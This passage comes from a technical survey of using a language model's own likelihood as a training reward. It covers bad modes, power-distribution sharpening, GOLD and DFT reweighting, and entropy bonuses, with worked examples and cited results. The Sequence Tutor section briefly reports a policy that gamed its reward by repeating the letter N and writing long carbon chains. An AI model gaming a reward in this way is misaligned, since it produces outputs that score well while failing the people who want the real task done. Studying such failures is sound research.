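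The paper tests the idea on stories using an interval around the model's entropy for each prompt, one standard deviation either way. Human texts and the three best-rated model outputs fell inside this interval significantly more often than random samples from the model did. Texts inside it also had higher average ratings than texts outside it. These results support the claim that excessive probability is a bad sign, but they barely test whether too little probability is also one, because fewer than 5% of the rated texts were less probable than the interval. The paper also acknowledges that the theorem behind the coin example doesn't strictly apply to language models, because their next token can depend on everything before it and their texts end.

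A text with a typical score isn't necessarily good either. Sixty heads followed by forty tails has exactly the same probability as a well-mixed sequence with the same counts, but nobody would expect to see it. Rewarding scores close to the entropy could produce text that mixes loops with gibberish in proportions that give a typical score.

### Whether the highest-scoring output has to be bad

Researchers disagree about whether bad modes come from faults in the training data or from the nature of open-ended tasks. Cleaning the data helps only with the first cause.

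Eikema and Aziz blame the practice of searching for the mode, the translation the model considers most probable. They drew 1,000 samples per sentence from several translation models. On held-out sentences from the training data, the distinct translations in those samples covered between 16.4% and 57.8% of the probability on average, depending on the language pair. No single translation represents a distribution that wide, and they consider its mode essentially arbitrary. The samples matched human translations reasonably well in length, vocabulary and word order, while beam search outputs matched them less closely. They conclude that maximum-likelihood training had fitted the models well enough, and recommend choosing the candidate that is most similar, on average, to other samples from the model.

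Yoshida and colleagues argue that bad modes come from contamination, which hides good outputs that would otherwise score highest. The fluent translations they found by fixing the length support this explanation, as do the low rates of empty modes in models fine-tuned on complete responses. The results with label smoothing suggest something similar, since that stray probability comes from the training method rather than from translation itself.

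The two accounts are more compatible than the dispute suggests. High entropy makes the mode rare, but a rare output can still be good. If the worked example had no misplaced probability, its mode would be one of the 1,000 good answers. High entropy matters because it allows a little contamination to make a bad output the mode, as with the scientific abstracts. At the opposite extreme, *Sampling-Based Approximations to Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* (2021) cites a result that bad modes do not seem to affect models of morphological inflection, the task of producing the right form of a word, where there is usually one correct answer.

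Contamination can't fully explain why the highest-scoring outputs are poor. The coin example has no faulty data, yet its mode still misrepresents the coin. Aboulalaâ makes a similar point about text: a writer who always takes the most probable next word is entirely predictable and conveys almost nothing. Clean data may remove empty strings and copied prompts but still leave a bland mode.

Eikema and Aziz defend maximum likelihood by showing that the fitted distribution is good as a whole, but they recommend against using its mode. Training on a plain likelihood reward leads to that mode, so their defence gives little support for using likelihood as a reward.

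### Sharpening on mathematics and code

On problems with a correct answer, outputs that a model scores highly are often better. Huang and colleagues use "sharpening" to mean any process that shifts a model towards the outputs it already scores highest. In their main test, they drew up to 50 responses per question and kept the one with the highest log-probability. The models included Phi-3.5-Mini, Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5, and the tasks included school and competition mathematics.

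Keeping the most likely response was more accurate than taking a random sample for every combination of model and task. On every task, it also beat greedy decoding for at least one model. Correct responses tended to have higher log-probabilities than incorrect ones. Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned models on the responses they had kept. Phi-3.5-Mini's accuracy relative to greedy decoding rose by 19% on competition mathematics, but by only 1.8% on school mathematics.

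In some cases, accuracy fell as the number of responses grew. One cause was a weak model whose probabilities carried little information about correctness. The other was length, since GPT-3.5's most likely responses to school mathematics problems were short ones that skipped the working, and these were more often wrong. Dividing the log-probability by length generally gave larger improvements.

Picking the best of 50 samples is also a mild form of optimisation. In the worked example, it returns an empty output about 40% of the time, because about 40% of 50-sample sets contain one. On GPT-2's open-ended text, where less than 0.5% of the probability lay beyond the turning point, it would select an output from beyond that point at most 22% of the time. A policy with enough training could produce such outputs every time.

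Power distributions make the amount of sharpening adjustable. They raise the probability of every complete output to a power $\alpha$ and rescale:

$$p_\alpha(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y \mid x)^\alpha}{\sum_{y'} p(y' \mid x)^\alpha}$$

A power of 1 leaves the model unchanged, and larger powers concentrate probability on the mode. This is closely related to training on a likelihood reward. Huang and colleagues show that if the reward is the model's own log-probability and the policy pays a penalty of weight $\beta$ for its KL divergence from that model, the best policy is a power distribution with $\alpha = 1 + 1/\beta$. In the worked example, sharpening has the following effect:

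| Power $\alpha$ | Good answers | Empty output | Other bad outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.0% | 1.0% | 4.0% |
| 1.5 | 96.6% | 3.3% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 90.0% | 10.0% | Under 0.01% |
| 4 | 7.5% | 92.5% | Under 0.01% |

A little sharpening improves the outputs by removing errors spread thinly over many of them, but more sharpening makes the outputs worse because one error has its probability concentrated on a single output. Sharpening should therefore help on mathematics if wrong solutions are scattered and correct ones are individually more probable.

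*Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) tested power distributions on language models. Lowering the temperature, the usual way to make a model less random, does not produce a power distribution, because it sharpens the probabilities of each token separately. Suppose two opening tokens, A and B, are equally probable. A leads to two outputs with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.4, and B leads to two with probabilities of 0.25 each. Changing the temperature leaves A and B equally probable at the first step. A power distribution that squares the probabilities of whole outputs gives A a 58% share, because the most probable output begins with A.

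Nobody can add up the powers of all possible outputs, so Karan and Du used the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. Their program takes a draft, picks a random position and regenerates everything after it. It then accepts the new draft with a probability that depends on the two drafts' likelihoods, and repeats. They compared the results with those of the same models trained on mathematics problems using GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

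| Model and test | Unmodified sampling | Low temperature | Power of 4 | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, programming | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, mathematics | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, programming | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |

These are large gains for a method with no training and no answer checker, although on mathematics a low temperature alone accounts for most of them. The responses didn't get shorter. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 679 tokens on the mathematics problems, up from 600. A power of 4 worked best, and accuracy was fairly stable from 2 upwards. Karan and Du say that maximising likelihood outright is not necessarily best for reasoning. *Power-SMC* (2026) sampled from the same distribution with a much faster algorithm, and matched or beat the Metropolis–Hastings results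 in 13 of 16 combinations of model and test.

Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues had tried almost the same thing on open-ended text in 2020. They sampled from a power distribution and discarded everything beyond the turning point, but this did poorly against token-by-token alternatives. But in Karan and Du's one open-ended test, which measured general helpfulness, an AI judge rated power sampling above unmodified sampling for all three models, and above low temperature for two of them. These models were far stronger than GPT-2, so the task alone can't explain the difference between the studies.

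Power sampling is of limited help on harder problems. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with a power of 4 on three base models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. On the same set of mathematics problems, power sampling beat ordinary sampling at a temperature of 0.6, a stricter baseline than unmodified sampling, by 2.4 to 3.5 percentage points. For Qwen3-4B, the gain came mostly from solving familiar problems more reliably. Power sampling solved 400 of the 500 problems within eight attempts, and ordinary sampling solved 408.

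On AIME, a much harder competition, power sampling gave no consistent gain. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the 2024 problems fell from 20.0% to 16.7%, while a version trained by reinforcement learning on correct answers reached 26.7%. The AIME responses also showed problems seen in translation and GPT-2. With power sampling, the share that ended in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%, and the share with no final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%.

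## Scoring only the reference outputs

A fitted model can give its highest score to an empty output, but this does no harm if the model is never used to score one. Pang and He's offline algorithm, GOLD, avoids the problem by using the fitted model's probabilities as a reward only on the reference outputs. Ordinary fine-tuning also trains only on the references, so the two methods differ only in how much weight they give each token.

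### Deriving the update

The policy gradient is the change in a policy's parameters that raises its average reward fastest:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\sum_t Q_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)\right]$$

The return $Q_t$ is the total reward from token $t$ to the end of the text. The higher a token's return, the more the update raises its probability.

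This average is over texts that the policy writes. GOLD has only the references, which come from a different distribution, the behaviour policy $\pi_b$ (here, the people who wrote them). Importance weights correct for the difference. They make a reference count for more if the policy is likelier to produce it than its human source was:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_b}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_b(y \mid x)} \sum_t Q_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)\right]$$

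The correction is exact only if the source can produce everything the policy can. A finite set of references can't, so in practice every output outside the set counts as having zero reward.

Pang and He simplify the weight in two ways. First, GOLD keeps only the ratio for token $t$ instead of multiplying the ratios for every token in the text, because that product varies enormously. If each of 20 tokens is 1.5 times as probable under the policy as under the source, the product is about 3,300, and if each is two-thirds as probable, it is about 0.0003. Using a single ratio makes training steadier but biases it, because the update no longer depends on how likely the policy was to write the prefix.

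The other simplification concerns $\pi_b$, which nobody knows. Pang and He treat all the references as equally probable, which turns the denominator into a constant that the learning rate can absorb. The result is a weighted sum over the references:

$$\nabla_\theta J \approx \sum_{\text{references}} \sum_t \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x) \, Q_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

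Maximum likelihood uses the same sum without the first two factors.

Because the denominator is constant, GOLD gives an improbable token a low weight whether the token is bad or shares its probability with many good alternatives. Suppose people continue a prefix in ten equally good ways, and the policy correctly gives each a probability of 0.1. The true ratio is 0.1/0.1, so each continuation should have a weight of 1, but GOLD gives it a weight of 0.1.

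### The three rewards

Pang and He tried three rewards. GOLD-δ gives a text a reward of 1 if it is one of the references and 0 otherwise, so $Q_t = 1$ for every reference token. GOLD-p rewards each token with $\log p_{\text{MLE}}(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$, and GOLD-s with the probability $p_{\text{MLE}}(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$ itself.

GOLD-p's rewards add up to the text's log-likelihood, which is the logarithm of the product of its token probabilities, so one very improbable token can lower the total sharply. GOLD-s's rewards add up to the sum of those probabilities, so a single token can lower the total by at most 1. If every token in a 20-token reference has a probability of 0.9 and one drops to 0.001, GOLD-p's total falls from -2.1 to -8.9, while GOLD-s's falls from 18.0 to 17.1.

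GOLD needs a few adjustments to train well. A lower bound on the importance weight gives improbable tokens some influence. A lower bound on $p_{\text{MLE}}$ keeps its logarithm from becoming very negative. GOLD also cuts off the return after five steps. Without this cutoff, the first token of a 50-token reference could have a GOLD-s return close to 50, while the last token's could not exceed 1.

The last adjustment is a baseline, a constant that GOLD subtracts from the return. A constant baseline reduces noise in on-policy training without changing the average update, but on a fixed set of references it changes what the policy learns. The rewards in GOLD-p are log-probabilities, which are never positive, so without a sufficiently negative baseline GOLD-p would make every reference less probable.

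### One update by hand

In this example, the reference is the three-token "The ferry sank", ignoring the end token, and the policy starts as a copy of the fitted model. Raising the score of a token with probability $p$ by a small amount raises $\log p$ by $1-p$ times as much. Maximum likelihood therefore pushes the score up by $1-p$, and GOLD pushes it up by $p \times Q_t \times (1-p)$. The table shows these pushes, with a baseline of -4 for GOLD-p and no baseline for the other two rewards.

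| Token | Probability | Maximum likelihood | GOLD-δ | GOLD-s | GOLD-p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.135 | 0.081 |
| ferry | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.054 | 0.090 |
| sank | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.827 |

For "ferry" under GOLD-s, the return is 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6, the weight is 0.1 and $1-p$ is 0.9, so the push is their product, 0.054. Under GOLD-p, the return is log 0.1 + log 0.5 = -3.00. Subtracting the baseline gives 1.00, and multiplying by the same weight and $1-p$ gives a push of 0.090. Without the baseline, the three GOLD-p pushes would be -0.28, -0.27 and -0.17.

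Maximum likelihood puts 60% of its total push on "ferry", the word the model gave the lowest probability, compared with 21% for GOLD-δ, 17% for GOLD-s and 9% for GOLD-p. The smaller shares are an improvement if the improbable word is a typing error or an arbitrary choice. But here "ferry" carries most of the meaning, and a model that had never seen the word in this context would learn it slowly with GOLD.

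### Better outputs, narrower coverage

In Pang and He's question-generation task, a model reads a passage and writes a question about it. Maximum likelihood scored 14.23 BLEU, GOLD-δ 14.96, GOLD-p 15.93 and GOLD-s 16.10. The importance weights alone therefore added 0.73 points, and the fitted model's probabilities added as much as 1.14 more, so the probabilities must have carried some useful information about which reference tokens to learn from. GOLD also beat maximum likelihood on summarisation and translation, and people who compared 200 pairs of outputs preferred GOLD's more often.

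Meanwhile, perplexity on held-out references rose from 29 to 158. The geometric mean probability of the tokens in human questions therefore fell by a factor of about 5.4, which compounds to about 100 billion over a 15-token question. A few tokens with probabilities near zero may account for much of the change, but the policy had clearly stopped covering much of what people write.

Suppose, for example, that 60% of the references continue a prefix with token A and 40% with token B. Under maximum likelihood, the best policy matches these proportions. Without a lower bound on its weight $p$, GOLD-δ maximises the average probability of the reference tokens instead of their average log-probability, because $p \nabla \log p = \nabla p$. The best policy then gives A 100% and B nothing. With a lower bound of 0.1, B would keep about 6.7%.

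This narrowing can be useful. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) describes a system for programming contests, where one correct program is enough and covering every human solution wastes probability. Its developers used GOLD-δ with a gentler weight, $\max(\sqrt{p}, 0.05)$. When $\sqrt{p}$ is above 0.05, the best policy under this weight sharpens the human distribution at each token by squaring the proportions and rescaling them, so A would get 69% and B 31%.

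### What the references can and cannot teach

In the worked example of 1,000 good answers, GOLD never uses the fitted model's score of -4.61 for the empty output, because it trains only on the good answers. Each update raises the probability of a good answer, and since probabilities sum to one, the probability of the empty output tends to fall. The policy can't be rewarded for a poor output that isn't among the references, however highly the fitted model would have scored it.

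Pang and He warn against using these rewards on-policy, because the rewards can't separate good outputs from bad ones across the whole output space. GOLD-δ would give zero to both an excellent paraphrase of a reference and gibberish, and the other two rewards inherit the fitted model's errors. The rewards work in GOLD because the references are already good, so the rewards only need to set how much each reference counts.

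This also limits what the policy can learn from GOLD. GOLD never marks a particular output as bad, and it never finds good outputs that are missing from the references. Like maximum likelihood, it also doesn't train the policy on prefixes that people never write.

Faulty references can still cause poor outputs. Suppose again that 1% of the references in the worked example are blank, and that the good answers begin with more than 99 different, equally common tokens. The end token is then the most common first token, and under GOLD-δ with no lower bound the best policy always gives a blank output. GOLD-s is much more resistant, because a blank reference has a return of only 0.01, while the return at the start of a real answer includes several larger rewards. A developer can also find and delete blank references before training, which is much easier than anticipating every bad output a policy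 might find.

### Importance weights on curated data

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 also reweight the references. *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a similar split, in which expert data determines the direction of an update and the current policy regulates its size.

Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, start from outputs that someone has filtered, keeping the successes and discarding the failures. They apply the inequality $u \geq 1 + \log u$ to the importance ratio $u = \pi_\theta(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$, where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the source of the data. If a success earns 1 and a failure 0, then

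$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}[u\,R(y)] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}[R(y) \log \pi_\theta(y)] + \text{constant}$$

Up to constants, the right-hand side is the objective of ordinary fine-tuning on the successes. Such fine-tuning therefore maximises a lower bound on the average reward, but the bound becomes looser as the policy moves away from the source. To tighten it, Qin and Springenberg multiply each example's log-probability by $q(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$, where $q$ is a slightly older copy of the policy. They limit how extreme these weights can become to keep a few examples from dominating.

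Qin and Springenberg illustrate this with two levers. The left lever gives a reward half the time and the right lever always does. If the source pulls each equally often, the successes contain twice as many right pulls as left. Ordinary fine-tuning copies that ratio and gets a reward 5/6 of the time, while the weighted version learns to pull the right lever every time. They note that this is a collapse to a single action, which happens to be the correct one in this example.

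Because GOLD drops the denominator, it can learn to pull the wrong lever. Suppose the source instead pulls left 80% of the time. Then 40% of all pulls are successful left pulls and 20% are successful right pulls. GOLD-δ would learn always to pull left, because left pulls are more common in the filtered data. Dividing by $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ corrects for how often the source tried each lever, so the policy still learns to pull right.

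That correction requires the source's probabilities. Qin and Springenberg fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on 1,000 worked solutions from Google's Gemini Flash. They couldn't obtain Gemini Flash's probabilities, so they substituted those of the model they were about to train. The resulting model solved 66.7% of the 30 AIME 2024 problems, compared with 56.7% for ordinary fine-tuning, a difference of only three problems. On a set of 500 easier problems, the scores were 94.8% and 94.4%.

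### Dynamic fine-tuning

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, approach the weighting from the opposite direction. They rewrite ordinary fine-tuning as if it were on-policy. The reward is then 1 for reproducing the reference exactly and 0 otherwise, with an extra weight of $1/\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. They argue that this weight destabilises training when the reference is improbable, and cancel it by multiplying each token's loss by the token's probability. They call the result dynamic fine-tuning, or DFT:

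$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DFT}} = -\sum_t \text{sg}\big(\pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)\big) \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

The "sg" (stop-gradient) makes the training program treat the weight as a constant, so the gradient is exactly that of GOLD-δ without a lower bound. Wu and colleagues criticise GOLD's derivation for assuming equally probable references, but their own derivation leads to the same update.

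The instability argument is weaker than it looks, because the $1/\pi_\theta$ factor cancels. It appears only because the rewritten formula samples from the policy, which produces the reference with probability $\pi_\theta$. As the "ferry" example shows, the gradient on a token's score never exceeds 1 in size under ordinary fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning does concentrate its updates on improbable tokens, and DFT changes how those updates are distributed.

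Wu and colleagues trained models on 100,000 worked mathematics solutions and tested them on five sets of problems. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, average accuracy was 21.3% before training, 23.6% after ordinary fine-tuning and 37.2% after DFT. On a smaller model, weighting each token by its own probability raised average accuracy from 15.9% to 31.6%, but weighting by the probability of the whole solution left it at 15.8%. Whole-solution probabilities are so small that they remove nearly all of the training signal. GOLD's per-token weight is only a crude approximation of the whole-solution probability, but it works much better.

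Much of DFT's improvement may come from sharpening, which means making the model less random. Wu and colleagues sampled answers at a temperature of 1, which favours a method that does this. DFT reached 68.2% on one of the five tests, a set of 500 problems. Karan and Du had got 69.0% with the same model and problems just by lowering the temperature. The comparison is rough because the model's starting scores differ between the two papers (40.1% and 49.6%).

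Later comparisons also found smaller gains. Gan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *GFT*, trained the 1.5-billion-parameter version of the model and tested it on similar problems. DFT scored 64.4%, close to the 64.9% that Wu and colleagues had reported. But ordinary fine-tuning scored 60.7%, far above the earlier 43.8%, so DFT's advantage fell from 21 percentage points to less than 4.

### When ignoring improbable tokens helps

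Probability weighting works badly when the references contain information the model hasn't learned. On Natural Questions, a set of factual queries, ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6%, while DFT lowered it to 30.1%. Wu and colleagues attribute this to DFT reinforcing the model's existing predictions, and they expect it to neglect hard or unusual examples for the same reason. GOLD has the same problem with rare references.

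Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, tested this systematically. Their losses have the form $(1 - p^\alpha)/\alpha$, which push the reference token's score by $p^\alpha(1-p)$. As $\alpha$ approaches 0 this becomes maximum likelihood, and $\alpha = 1$ gives the DFT gradient. (AlphaCode's square root corresponds to $\alpha = 1/2$.) They found that the best choice depended on how probable the references were before fine-tuning:

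| Task | Typical probability of a reference token before training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | About 0.8 | Probability weighting clearly better |
| Medical questions | About 0.5 | Little difference |
| Text-art puzzles | About 0.01 | Maximum likelihood clearly better |

On the puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B gave exactly the right answer 35.2% of the time after maximum-likelihood training and never after probability-weighted training. At a probability of 0.01, the weighting makes the push on a token 100 times smaller, so the model hardly learns. (The other three models solved at most 1.3% of the puzzles with either loss.)

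For mathematics, Li and colleagues also tried maximum likelihood leaving out every token with a probability below 0.2. Qwen2.5-Math-7B then averaged 38.2% across the tests, compared with 36.5% for probability weighting and 22.7% for unmodified maximum likelihood. The benefit seems to come mainly from ignoring improbable tokens, and less from the exact weights above the threshold. Before training, a developer can check whether this is likely to help by measuring the average probability the starting model gives the reference tokens.

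The weights also change during training. In *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025) prove that DFT's weighting gives a tighter lower bound on the average reward than ordinary fine-tuning does, but they also point out a feedback loop. References that are already probable get larger weights, so training makes them even more probable, and the policy concentrates on a shrinking part of the data.

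Their remedy is to add a penalty, $\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{base}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$, for moving away from the model's starting point. This KL averages over the starting model's predictions, so it is largest when the policy gives up on tokens that the starting model considered likely. It therefore restores some of the pressure towards coverage that the weighting removes. Zhu and colleagues tested it with LLaMA-2-7B on medical questions:

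| Training | Average accuracy, 10,000 examples | Average accuracy, 100,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.4% | 31.4% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 33.4% | 35.7% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning with KL penalty | 31.0% | 31.9% |
| DFT | 29.2% | 38.1% |
| DFT with KL penalty | 42.0% | 40.0% |

The penalty helped only when combined with the weighting. On the smaller dataset, DFT without the penalty did worse than no training, but on the larger one it beat ordinary fine-tuning, so the amount of data matters as well as the subject.

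Gan and colleagues' method, group fine-tuning (GFT), reduces the weight only on tokens whose probability is below a threshold. For each problem, they also combined one reference solution with three from a stronger model and four that the policy had just written. They scored all eight with a rule and trained the policy towards those that scored above the group's average. The policy could therefore learn from its own wrong answers, which neither GOLD nor DFT allows.

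On the mathematics test, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 70.5% with GFT, 64.4% with DFT, and 66.0% with GRPO, which used only the policy's own answers. But a DeepSeek model did slightly worse on that test with GFT than with ordinary fine-tuning, 44.8% against 46.5%. Because the policy writes half of each group, GFT also needs a reward that is reliable on text other than the references. It uses a rule, which works for mathematics but isn't available for most open-ended writing.

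## Scoring the policy's own outputs and the effect of an entropy bonus

GOLD scores only texts that the developer has chosen. In on-policy training, the reward is applied to the policy's own outputs, so the fitted model's errors matter on any text the policy can generate.

### The optimum without a bonus

For a given input, the average reward is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log p_{\text{MLE}}(y \mid x)$$

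This weighted average of fixed scores is highest when all the weight is on the largest score, so the best policy always produces the mode. In the worked example, a copy of the fitted model scores -7.21 on average, while an empty output scores -4.61.

Training doesn't necessarily reach this optimum, because the policy learns only from outputs it generates. A policy that starts as a copy of the fitted model would find the empty output quickly, since it would generate it once in every hundred attempts. In practice, it would never directly generate a bad output with a starting probability of $10^{-50}$, but it could reach one gradually, for instance if each update made repetition slightly more common.

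### Adding an entropy bonus

Huszár's remedy for this collapse was to reward variety as well. Giving that entropy bonus a weight $b$ changes the objective to

$$J_b(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log p_{\text{MLE}}(y \mid x) - b \log \pi(y \mid x)\right]$$

The second term pays the policy for outputs that it rarely produces. To find the optimum, define a power distribution $q(y) = p_{\text{MLE}}(y \mid x)^{1/b} / Z$, where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Then $\log p_{\text{MLE}} = b \log q + b \log Z$, and substituting this gives

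$$J_b(\pi) = -b\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, q) + b \log Z$$

$Z$ does not depend on the policy, and the KL is zero only when $\pi = q$. The best policy is therefore proportional to $p_{\text{MLE}}^{1/b}$.

When $b = 1$, this is Huszár's reverse-KL objective with the fitted model in place of the distribution of human outputs, so the optimum is the fitted model. A developer working with text already has that model and could have sampled from it directly. If likelihood tracks quality, improving on those samples requires $b < 1$, which sharpens the distribution towards its mode, even if the mode is a poor output.

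A KL penalty limits this sharpening but doesn't prevent it. The KL-penalised objective of Huang and colleagues, with penalty weight $\beta$, is equivalent to one with an entropy bonus of weight $b = \beta/(1+\beta)$, which is below 1 for every positive $\beta$. At $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy raises the fitted model's probabilities to the power 11, and in the worked example it would return an empty output almost every time.

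### The bonus in the worked example

The table gives the best policy for several weights.

| Bonus weight $b$ | Power $1/b$ | Good answers | Empty output | Other bad outputs | Average log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 43.5% | 0.1% | 56.4% | -10.82 |
| 1 | 1 | 95.0% | 1.0% | 4.0% | -7.21 |
| 0.83 | 1.2 | 97.3% | 1.6% | 1.0% | -6.99 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 90.0% | 10.0% | Under 0.01% | -6.72 |
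| 0.33 | 3 | 46.2% | 53.8% | Under 0.01% | -5.69 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 7.5% | 92.5% | Under 0.01% | -4.78 |
| 0 | No limit | 0% | 100% | 0% | -4.61 |

As the power rises, the share of good answers first grows and then collapses, because two ratios grow at different rates. At first, a good answer is 950 times as probable as any one of the 40,000 miscellaneous bad outputs, and the empty output is about 10.5 times as probable as a good answer. Squaring the probabilities raises these ratios to about 900,000 and 111. The miscellaneous outputs vanish almost at once, but they held only 4% of the probability, so removing them can add at most four percentage points to the share of good answers. The empty output's share keeps growing. The share of good answers peaks at 97.4% when the power is about 1.27 ($b = 0.79$), and beyond a power of 2.93 the empty output is more probable than all the good answers together.

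A bonus that is too large also does harm. At $b = 2$ the policy puts most of its probability on the miscellaneous bad outputs because there are so many of them.

Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, prove a general rule for when sharpening helps. If $r^\star$ is the true quality of an output and $\alpha$ is the power, then

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_{p_\alpha}[r^\star] = \mathrm{Cov}_{p_\alpha}\left(r^\star, \log p_{\text{MLE}}\right)$$

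Sharpening the policy improves average quality as long as the better outputs tend to be more probable among those it currently produces. In the worked example, a good answer scores -6.96, and the covariance between quality and score is positive while the policy's average score is below that. The average passes -6.96 at a power of 1.27, where the covariance turns negative. A developer could estimate the covariance by rating a sample from the fitted model, but a positive estimate supports only a small increase in sharpening, because the sign can change as the policy sharpens.

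Tomihari and Sato checked the rule on mathematics problems with artificial rewards, some of which rose with likelihood while others fell. The change produced by power sampling was roughly proportional to the covariance. As a control, they applied power sampling to a network with random weights. Its average log-likelihood per token rose from -13.4 to -12.4, but its accuracy stayed at zero.

### Why training differs from a low temperature

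Lowering the sampling temperature rarely produces empty answers, which might suggest that sharpening by training is just as safe. But temperature works token by token, unlike the optimum above, and Tomihari and Sato show that the difference depends on how varied the continuations are. Compared with a temperature of $1/\alpha$, a power $\alpha$ changes the odds of token $u$ against token $v$ by a factor of

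$$\exp\big((\alpha - 1)(H_v - H_u)\big)$$

where $H_u$ is the Rényi entropy of the text that follows $u$. (Rényi entropy is a relative of ordinary entropy that gives extra weight to the likelier outcomes.) Nothing follows the end token, so its value is zero, the lowest possible.

Suppose every good answer in the worked example opens with the same token, with probability 0.95, and the answers diverge after that. At a temperature of 0.25, the policy returns an empty output about once in 80 million attempts, but at a power of 4 it does so 92.5% of the time. A thousand equally likely continuations have a Rényi entropy of $\log 1000$, so the odds of an empty output differ between the two cases by a factor of $1000^3$, or one billion.

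Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, trained models directly towards the power distribution. Each token's reward was $\alpha \log p - \log \pi$, where $p$ is the starting model. This is the objective above with $b = 1/\alpha$, up to a constant factor. Each update credited a token with the total reward from that token to the end of the output, so early choices were also rewarded for allowing varied continuations. They raised the power in stages from 1.5 to 4, training for 200 steps at each stage. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly.

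| Model and test | Unmodified sampling | Low temperature | Trained towards power 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, mathematics | 73.1 | 75.4 | 78.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, science | 35.9 | 35.1 | 41.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, mathematics | 38.9 | 41.7 | 43.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, science | 29.1 | 29.4 | 29.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B base, mathematics | 39.0 | 63.1 | Collapsed |

The base model's outputs became so short that Talwar and colleagues reported no accuracy for it. They suggest that the two chat-trained models kept a reasonable length because their chat training had given them a strong prior over answer length.

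This result changes how we should interpret the power-sampling experiments on mathematics and code. Karan and Du found that responses didn't get shorter, but according to Talwar and colleagues, the existing samplers never get close to the power distribution with a realistic amount of computation. The samplers mostly pick the likeliest of a few drafts, and they avoid the short outputs because they fail to converge. On the base model, one such sampler scored 70.6% in mathematics, while a method that approximated the same target more closely failed. Training with a likelihood reward could therefore produce worse outputs when the optimiser is better.

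Mild sharpening looked more useful. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a power of 1.5 raised the chance that at least one of many attempts was correct, while higher powers lowered it.

### Sequence Tutor

In *Sequence Tutor*, an early use of likelihood in a reward, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) combined it with a second reward for following rules of composition, such as staying in key and repeating motifs. They first fitted a small network to melodies from 30,000 songs. The network's own melodies were dull, and 63.3% of its notes belonged to excessively repeated stretches. The researchers then froze a copy of the network and trained a policy on the copy's log-probability for each note plus $r/c$, where $r$ is the reward for following the rules and the constant $c$ sets how much the rules count.

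They compared a version without an entropy term, whose optimum is a single fixed choice at each step, with two versions that subtracted $\log \pi$. Those two have the optimum

$$\pi(y) \propto p_{\text{MLE}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/c}$$

This is the $b = 1$ case with another reward added. Without the rules, optimisation would return the fitted model, so all of the improvement must come from the rules. The likelihood term only keeps the policy near the music that the model was fitted to.

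All three versions cut the share of excessively repeated notes to 0.03% or less, and listeners preferred each of them to the fitted model. The average log-probability of their melodies fell as they learned the rules. Of the three, listeners least liked the version whose melodies scored highest under the fitted model. Jaques and colleagues could have raised the scores of all three by weakening the rules, but thought the results sounded worse. Listeners liked the version without an entropy term as much as the better of the other two, although Jaques and colleagues had restored some randomness to it by sampling its notes after training.

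The same method had mixed results on molecules written as strings of characters. The share of valid strings rose from 30.3% to 35.8%, but a measure of how drug-like the molecules were fell from 0.678 to 0.417. The policy had earned reward by repeating the single letter N or writing long chains of carbon, until Jaques and colleagues added penalties for both. Even then it favoured simple molecules with many carbon atoms. The likelihood term contributed to this exploitation, because carbon is very probable under the fitted model.

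### VIPER: likelihood as a reward for control

Matching the fitted model can achieve something new in robotics, though not in text, because a model fitted to videos predicts images and can't issue motor commands. A policy that made the robot's camera images follow the fitted distribution would have learned the task, even at $b = 1$.

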